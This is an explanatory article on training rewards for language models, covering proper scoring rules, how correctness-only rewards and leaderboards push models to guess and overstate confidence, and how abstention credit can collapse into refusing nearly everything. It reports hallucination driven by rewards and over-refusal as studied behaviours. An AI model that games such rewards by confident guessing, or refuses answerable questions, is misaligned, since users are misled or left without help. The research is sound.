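# Rewarding calibrated confidence or only correct answers when training language models

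## What does it mean to reward a model's confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer is correct, a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer the model would get right every time, and training does nothing to make the model show users the difference. Some researchers have tried to change this by making the score also depend on the confidence the model expresses.

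Most of this work uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. In each round of training, the model writes several responses to a question and the program scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. These changes add up over many thousands of questions. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, rates each response by its score relative to those of the other responses to the same question.

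The usual score, as defined in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), is 1 when the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 when it does not. "I don't know" therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Under this binary correctness reward, a model earns the same amount whether it writes "90% sure" or "30% sure" beside the same answer. The two main changes researchers have proposed are to give partial credit for abstention (declining to answer) and to ask for a probability beside each answer and score that too. Scoring a probability requires defining what the number stands for and choosing a score that favours a truthful one.

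### Three meanings of "confidence"

Suppose a user asks what year the Titanic sank, and a model answers "1912" and adds "80%". The word "confidence" could refer to the probability with which the network generates the tokens "1912", to the 80% it writes, or to some internal degree of belief that 1912 is the right year. All three differ from the success probability *p*, the probability that the answer is correct.

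The generation probability is the probability that a model produces a particular string of text. A model might divide its probability among "1912", "in 1912" and "April 1912", so that each string looks doubtful even though the model never gives another year. The opposite error, in which a doubtful answer looks certain, is common in models that reason at length before answering. Such a model has usually settled on its answer during the reasoning, so the last few tokens are close to certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

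The written number is the stated confidence, *q*, and it is only loosely related to the generation probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied one model, Gemma 3 27B. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in its stated confidence, whereas the network's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. So the model seems to draw on some further evaluation of the answer when it states its confidence. It is less clear whether stated confidence or generation probability better predicts correctness. Earlier comparisons reached different conclusions,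 and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to how researchers measure each signal, since the ranking can change even when the answers stay the same.

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a precise model in which a credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that language models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive. Researchers try to measure a model's credence by asking it for a number, counting how often it gives the same answer over repeated trials, or reading the probability it gives to the word "True" after a statement. Keeling and Street point out that each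 method could yield a useful, well-behaved number without measuring a credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead infer one hidden number from a model's responses to many prompts about the same case, then test whether that number predicts the remaining responses.

The scores below apply to the confidence a model states in its text, because a training reward has to use something a program can read. Whether that stated confidence reflects an underlying credence is a separate question.

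### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The table shows three imaginary models that give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Answers | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
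| 1–4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6–7 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Model A outputs a confidence of 0.80 for five answers, four of them correct, and 0.40 for five others, two of them correct. Both gaps are zero, so its ECE is zero. Model C is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 and 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.85. Its gaps are 0.15 and 0.45, which average to an ECE of 0.30.

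AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Model C has the same AUROC because it ranks the answers in the same order, although its confidence is far too high.

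Model B states 0.60 every time. Six of its ten answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a similar case in weather forecasting. A forecast of Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July that simply repeats the historical record for that date is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is. They say a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that calibration allows. Model B, which always states its base rate, meets only the calibration condition.

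Real systems can also score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the binary correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and used the average generation probability of its answer tokens as a confidence score. The AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method they tested on those questions, but the ECE was 0.36. The model's accuracy was 63%, so an ECE of about that size would be expected if the probabilities were close to 1 on nearly every answer. The small differences among them still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

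Neither measure makes a convenient reward. Both describe a collection of answers, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. A model could also bring its ECE to zero by copying Model B. Training needs to score each answer together with its stated confidence, so that the average score is highest when the confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct.

### Proper scoring rules

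A scoring rule is a function that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a score. For one answer it consists of two payments, *S*(*q*, 1) if the answer is right and *S*(*q*, 0) if it is wrong. When the true success probability is *p*, the expected score of the report *q* is

*S*(*q*; *p*) = *p* · *S*(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) · *S*(*q*, 0).

The rule is proper if reporting *q* = *p* gives the highest expected score for every *p*, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Strictness matters because, with the answer held fixed, even the binary correctness reward is trivially proper. Every report gets the same score, so none beats the truthful one. Gneiting and Raftery's example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which for a yes-or-no event gives a score of 1 when the forecaster assigned the actual outcome a probability above one half.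 If *p* is 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected score as 0.7.

Scores here are rewards, so higher is always better. Gneiting and Raftery also treat scores as rewards, whereas Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties to minimise and note that most recent work does the same. Damani and colleagues define their scoring rules as losses, then negate the one they use for training. The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, but a reader who mistakes one convention for the other will confuse the best report with the worst.

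The idea came out of meteorology. In 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a way to score weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and proposed the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. As a reward, the Brier score is −(*q* − 1)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Its expected value is

−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −*q*² + 2*pq* − *p*.

Adding and subtracting *p*² completes the square:

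−(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the squared term contains *q*. It is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the truthful report is the only best one, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The remaining term, −*p*(1 − *p*), is the loss due to the uncertainty itself. This loss is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong.

The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: log *q* for a right answer, log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), and its derivative with respect to *q* is

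*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

This derivative is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it. The expected score rises until *q* = *p* and then falls, so the log score is also strictly proper.

Someone designing a reward without this theory might well choose a linear score, which gives *q* for a right answer and 1 − *q* for a wrong one. It looks reasonable, since confidence pays when the answer is right and doubt pays when it is wrong. But the expected score is

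*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*,

a straight line in *q*. If *p* is above one half the line slopes upward and the best report is 1. If *p* is below one half the best report is 0, and at exactly one half every report does equally well. A model that learned to maximise this score would state certainty about everything. Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding score for continuous quantities fails in a similar way, "despite its intuitive appeal".

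The following table gives the expected scores, with natural logarithms, when the success probability is 0.7.

| Report *q* | Brier | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | −0.294 | −1.389 | 0.696 |

The Brier and log scores are both highest at 0.70, but the log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. Stating 0.99 lowers the expected Brier score about twice as much as stating 0.50 does, and lowers the expected log score more than nine times as much. This is because the log score has no lower bound. A model that states 100% and is wrong receives minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier reward is −1.

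On the ten answers from the earlier table, the average Brier reward is −0.20 for Model A, −0.24 for Model B, which reports the base rate, and −0.31 for Model C. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way of splitting such averages into miscalibration, discrimination and the underlying uncertainty of the outcomes. Uncertainty lowers all three averages by 0.24, because each model is right six times in ten. Discrimination, or separating better answers from worse ones, raises the averages for Models A and C by 0.04, and miscalibration lowers Model C's by 0.11. Neither changes Model B's average. A proper score therefore gives Model B a lower reward than Model A, although the two have the same ECE.

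### The general form

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they share one geometric description. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, and the statistician L. J. Savage worked it out for events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a more general version. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of a truthful forecaster when the success probability is *p*. A rule is proper when *G* is convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) and each report *q* earns the forecaster the straight line that touches *G* at *q*:

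*S*(*q*; *p*) = *G*(*q*) + *G*′(*q*)(*p* − *q*).

Here *G*′(*q*) is the slope of *G* at *q*. Choosing a report amounts to choosing a line, and the score is the height of that line at the true *p*. Since a line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, no report can earn more than *G*(*p*), and the truthful report earns exactly that. If *G* is strictly convex, with no flat or straight stretches, every other line lies below the curve at *p* and the rule is strictly proper. (The theorem also requires that the scores be finite, apart from infinite penalties such as the log score's, and it allows *G* to have corners, where several lines touch.)

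For the Brier score *G*(*p*) is −*p*(1 − *p*), and for the log score it is *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The linear score shows why the line has to touch the curve without crossing it. Under the linear score, a truthful forecaster scores 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is also convex and is a stretched and shifted copy of the Brier curve. But the line for each report *q* is only half as steep as the curve at that point, so it crosses the curve (except at one half, where both are level). Where the line lies above the curve, a forecaster scores higher on average by reporting *q* than by reporting the true probability.

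A designer can multiply a proper score by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, does the latter when it adds the binary correctness reward to the Brier reward. Choosing a different *G* has larger consequences for a model in training, which is always an imperfect forecaster. All proper rules give the truth the best expected score, but two of them can rank imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes the difference.

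Once the model has written "1912", the answer is either right or wrong, so in that sense its success probability is 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and take *p* to express the uncertainty that remains for a predictor with limited information or computing power. In training, one can think of *p* as the share of right answers among all the cases that look the same to the model.

Finally, each of the proofs above holds *p* fixed while *q* varies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the usual guarantee of honesty applies only if the prediction cannot influence the outcome. This condition holds for a finished answer to a mathematics problem, since writing 70% or 90% underneath does not change whether the answer is right. It may not hold for a published forecast that a bank will suffer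 a run, because depositors may read the forecast and withdraw their money.

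## Why does paying only for correct answers produce guessing and overconfidence?

Under the binary correctness reward, an answer with success probability *p* earns *p* on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The paper uses it to explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

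The proof assumes that a grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response either 1 or 0, with at least one response earning 1. The model may not know which response is correct, but if the number of possible responses is finite, their chances of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has a chance above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday can still name a date and expect about 1/365 of a point.

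The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question and gets one right guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The average score is 0.125, so the right guess is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. GRPO makes the abstention and each wrong guess less likely, but the seven guesses' differences from the average add up to +0.125 (0.875 − 6 × 0.125). If all eight responses fail, their scores are equal and GRPO favours none of them. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes mostly from questions the model sometimes gets right. The stranger's birthday would add little, because eight random guesses would include the correct date only about 2% of the time.

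### Where errors begin and how benchmarks count them

Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They prove that a model meeting a weak calibration condition has an error rate in writing at least about twice its error rate in classifying. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with either task. For these facts, in a simplified setting, the share of hallucinated answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

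This bound applies only to pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage developers from doing so. In mid-2025 they examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards, and nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also name accuracy-based evaluation as a likely cause of unreliable answers. The survey by Kalai and colleagues is now slightly out of date, because one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' widely used index now penalises wrong answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking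 Methodology*.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the last two rows, the model was told that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
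| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini moves slightly ahead. Comparing GPT-5-mini's two rows gives a rough estimate of how many of its extra guesses were right. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about 62 more with the instruction, getting 6 right and 56 wrong. Its accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, with no penalty for the 56 wrong answers.

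### What happens to refusals during training

Benchmarks influence a model through its developers' choices, whereas a training reward changes the model directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary fact removed.

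All four models refused less often after training. On one set of word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Across the four models and three test sets, the final rate was 9% or lower in eleven of twelve cases. Most of the models had refused fairly rarely before training. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only when the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its final-answer box, so a model that explained what was missing and then boxed a number would count as having answered.

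The dominance argument alone does not predict this result, because when a question has no answer, *p* is 0 and a guess earns no more than a refusal. But the training problems all had answers, so refusing was never the better choice during training, and the models apparently learned to guess even on unanswerable questions.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar decline using a broader definition of abstention that also counts caveats and requests for clarification. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. To compare the stages of training, they tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The first two stages, which train on example responses and on preferences between responses, mostly increased abstention where it was appropriate. The last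 stage, reinforcement learning with a correctness check, reduced it. Results were consistent in a larger version of the model.

Questions that lack necessary context were an exception. On these, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, before any correctness reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses may have included too few such questions. So the binary reward is one cause of the drop in abstention, and the choice of training examples is probably another.

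### Why is the stated confidence too high?

A reward that favours guessing over abstaining does not necessarily make a model overstate its confidence. The binary reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so it does not favour a high number. Many training prompts, including those of Shi and colleagues, contain no request for a number. Something else must push *q* above *p*, and there are several possible causes.

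The simplest explanation is that the model was overconfident before this training began. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated, but they are referring to the probabilities with which models generate answers, not the confidence models state in writing. Finished models have often stated far too much confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, most models in the mid-2025 survey had calibration errors above 70%, and none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly. With accuracy that low, calibration errors this large imply high confidence on most answers. However, these models had been through every stage of training, so the figures do not identify which stage made them overconfident.

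The binary reward would do little to correct a model that starts out poorly calibrated. If the model usually writes "95%", training makes right answers with "95%" beside them more likely and wrong ones less likely, but it would do the same with any other number. Over many updates, chance could still narrow the range of numbers the model uses, and the model would most often settle on one it already used frequently.

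Guessing can also make a model overconfident even if its stated confidence stays the same. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the SimpleQA questions it answered without the instruction to guess, but only about 22% with it. If it had stated 45% confidence in every answer, it would have been close to calibrated in the first condition, but its confidence would have been about twice its accuracy in the second. Training that turns abstentions into guesses could have the same effect. However, such training also tends to raise accuracy on the practised tasks, which reduces overconfidence, so the net result depends on the questions.

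A third possibility is that long reasoning commits the model to an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. These models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Sometimes they invented the missing facts and carried on. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset.

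The last of these experiments changes only the length of the reasoning, not the model's parameters, so it is fairly good evidence that reasoning itself can suppress abstention. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a poorly specified reward led such models to sound definite, but developers made both models by training them on another model's reasoning, so reinforcement learning would have affected them only indirectly, through that reasoning. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

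The binary reward does have a direct effect on generation probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence gives 1912 a 40% chance of being the right year, 1911 a 35% chance and 1913 a 25% chance. If the model samples the three years in those proportions, its expected score is

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

If the model always writes "1912", its expected score is 0.40. Training therefore pushes the probability of "1912" towards 1, although the answer is right only 40% of the time. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results, in which the model trained for correctness gave its answer tokens probabilities near 1. The same effect would explain why models state too much confidence only if they based their stated confidence on their generation probabilities, and the weak correlations described earlier suggest that they mostly don't.

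Neither Shi and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues asked their models for a probability, so their experiments can't show which of these explanations is right. The binary reward can explain why inflated probabilities survive training, because it never penalizes them. The inflation itself more likely comes from the starting model, and extra guessing and long reasoning probably make it worse.

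### Current models when wrong answers cost points

Recent models vary widely in how often they answer when they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so scores run from −100 to 100. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

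Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong, or roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Ranking by accuracy would put Fable 5.1 about nine points ahead of Carbon, even though Fable 5.1 gives over four times as many wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

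Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the original version of the benchmark with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Later releases moved in both directions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went the other way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives it a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, yet its overall score was 7 points better. A penalty for wrong answers does not stop a more knowledgeable model from gaining points while it guesses more. (These figures come from the older version of the test, and its questions were easier.)

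### How much do incentives explain?

Public leaderboards alone cannot explain why one model in these results has a hallucination rate of 4% and another has a rate over 60%, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all face much the same leaderboards. In partial reply, Kalai and colleagues accept that many techniques reduce hallucination, and claim only that accuracy scores give developers a reason not to adopt them.

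They tested this claim by having a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, this technique reduced wrong answers for all four frontier models they tried, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The experiment does not show that any developer has rejected such a technique for that reason. That leaderboard scores influence decisions inside companies remains an inference, though a plausible one, since companies advertise these scores. The argument does not need this inference for a model trained directly on the binary correctness reward.

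Kirichenko and colleagues put more weight on models' ability. They found that models abstained more when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) described when to abstain, but they doubt that such a prompt can fix what they call a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". They also found that larger models were almost no better at abstaining, although *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better. If models cannot tell which questions they are unable to answer, changing the reward will not be enough.

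Still, there is good evidence that incentives matter. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The model also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although its training had covered only mathematics. That figure is harder to interpret because the answerable questions in the study were nearly all mathematical, so a model that refused almost any factual question would have scored just as well.

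Training a model to abstain can change how often it abstains much more than it improves its judgement of when to. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used 1,000 questions with retrieved documents to test models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89% of the questions where it should have, up from 36% for the model it was built from. But it also abstained on more than half of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%. The original model had correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B abstained on, not far below its 49% on all the answerable ones. So among answerable questions, the fine-tuned model was only slightly better than chance at picking out the ones it would have got wrong.

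## What does credit for abstaining achieve, and where does it break down?

Some school examinations discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers, and a training reward can do the same. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. An answer with success probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

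*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should decline to classify something.

A designer can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores *p* on average and abstaining scores *t*, so answering is better when *p* is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues show that this scheme is equivalent to the one with a penalty. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns 1, *t* and 0 into the penalty scheme's 1, 0 and −*L*, without changing which response has the higher expected score. They prefer partial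 credit because people find it easier to understand. If abstaining gets 75% credit, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numerical scores. The common scoring of +1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one, which *AA-Omniscience* uses, sets the threshold at 50% in both cases.

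### Stating the penalty in the question

A model cannot adjust to a penalty that graders apply without mentioning it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring beside the question. The prompt might say that an abstention earns 75% credit or, equivalently, that a mistake loses three points. The same model could then guess freely on one question and abstain on another, depending on the stated scoring.

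They tested the idea in February 2026 on four frontier models from 2025, using the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered the questions first with no mention of scoring, and then with a stated abstention credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They repeated each condition with the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores for penalties of 0 and 1. Each cell shows the score without the check, followed by the score with it.

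| Model | *L* = 0, unstated | *L* = 0, stated | *L* = 1, unstated | *L* = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score under that penalty, Grok 4's most of all. The check lowered only ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would give developers a steady reason to adopt such techniques. The second column supports this less strongly than the fourth, because abstaining was pointless when the instructions said there was no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers.

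At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. If a model gets *A* questions right and *W* wrong at a penalty of *L*, then *A* − *LW* is negative exactly when *A*/(*A* + *W*) is below *L*/(1 + *L*). The models were therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered when the prompt set a threshold of 75%, and on fewer than 90% when it set a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain nearly enough.

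The researchers ran the models on default settings with no tuning and do not present the results as a controlled comparison between models. They also acknowledge that questions without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Open rubrics test already-trained models, while *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is the binary correctness reward on a different scale.

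When Llama could consult retrieved documents, it answered 49% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 44% wrongly before training. Training with the binary reward raised correct answers to 60% but left 40% wrong, with almost no abstentions. Training with the three-way reward gave 57% correct and 19% wrong, which is half as many wrong answers as with the binary reward and about four points less accuracy. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

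The loss of accuracy was larger without documents. Averaged over four test sets, Qwen answered 29% of questions correctly after binary training and 19% after three-way training, below its 23% before any training. It answered 13% of questions incorrectly after three-way training, compared with 71% after binary training.

Wei and colleagues also changed the score for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. With an abstention score of *a*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 is above *a*, so the threshold for *p* is (1 + *a*)/2. The table adds these thresholds to their results for Llama on CRAG.

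| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed about six right answers and four wrong ones per hundred questions, so about 60% of the answers it gave up were right. In theory, these answers should have had success probabilities between 50% and 75%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed about one right answer and between seven and eight wrong ones, so the model gave up worse answers than expected. These comparisons are approximate because each row comes from a separate training run.

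Wei and colleagues recommend a score of 0 for abstaining because it produced the best result on their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones. On that measure, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model trained for a 50% threshold should score highest. If each abstention also earned half a point in the test, the model trained with a score of 0.5 for abstaining would come first, with 51.6 points to 49.2. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reward can move the threshold than that the threshold should be 50%.

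### How abstention collapses

On other questions, the same reward has produced models that refuse almost everything. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question and gets six wrong answers and two abstentions. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, the average reward is −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above average and the wrong answers are 0.25 below, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

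That is the intended result for this one question. But the update changes parameters that the model also uses for other questions, including some that it usually gets right. As abstention spreads, the model samples fewer answers, and right answers become too rare to reverse the trend. Once all eight responses to every question are abstentions, every reward is 0, so no response is better than average and training has no further effect.

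Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *KARL* when they trained the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. Among the sampled groups that mixed abstentions with answers, the most common kind contained wrong answers but no right ones. In such a group, any abstention score above the score for a wrong answer pushes the model towards abstaining. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With larger batches, accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely.

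Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why a model doesn't recover by itself. Let *a* be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and suppose the model computes *a* from an internal number *v* using the logistic function, *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). The expected score is *a* times the value of answering, and its slope with respect to *v* is

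*a*(1 − *a*) · [*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)].

The bracket is positive on an easy question, so training should push *v* back up. But when *a* is 0.001, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is also about 0.001, or 250 times smaller than when *a* is one half. The model almost never answers, so it almost never receives the reward that would make it answer more often.

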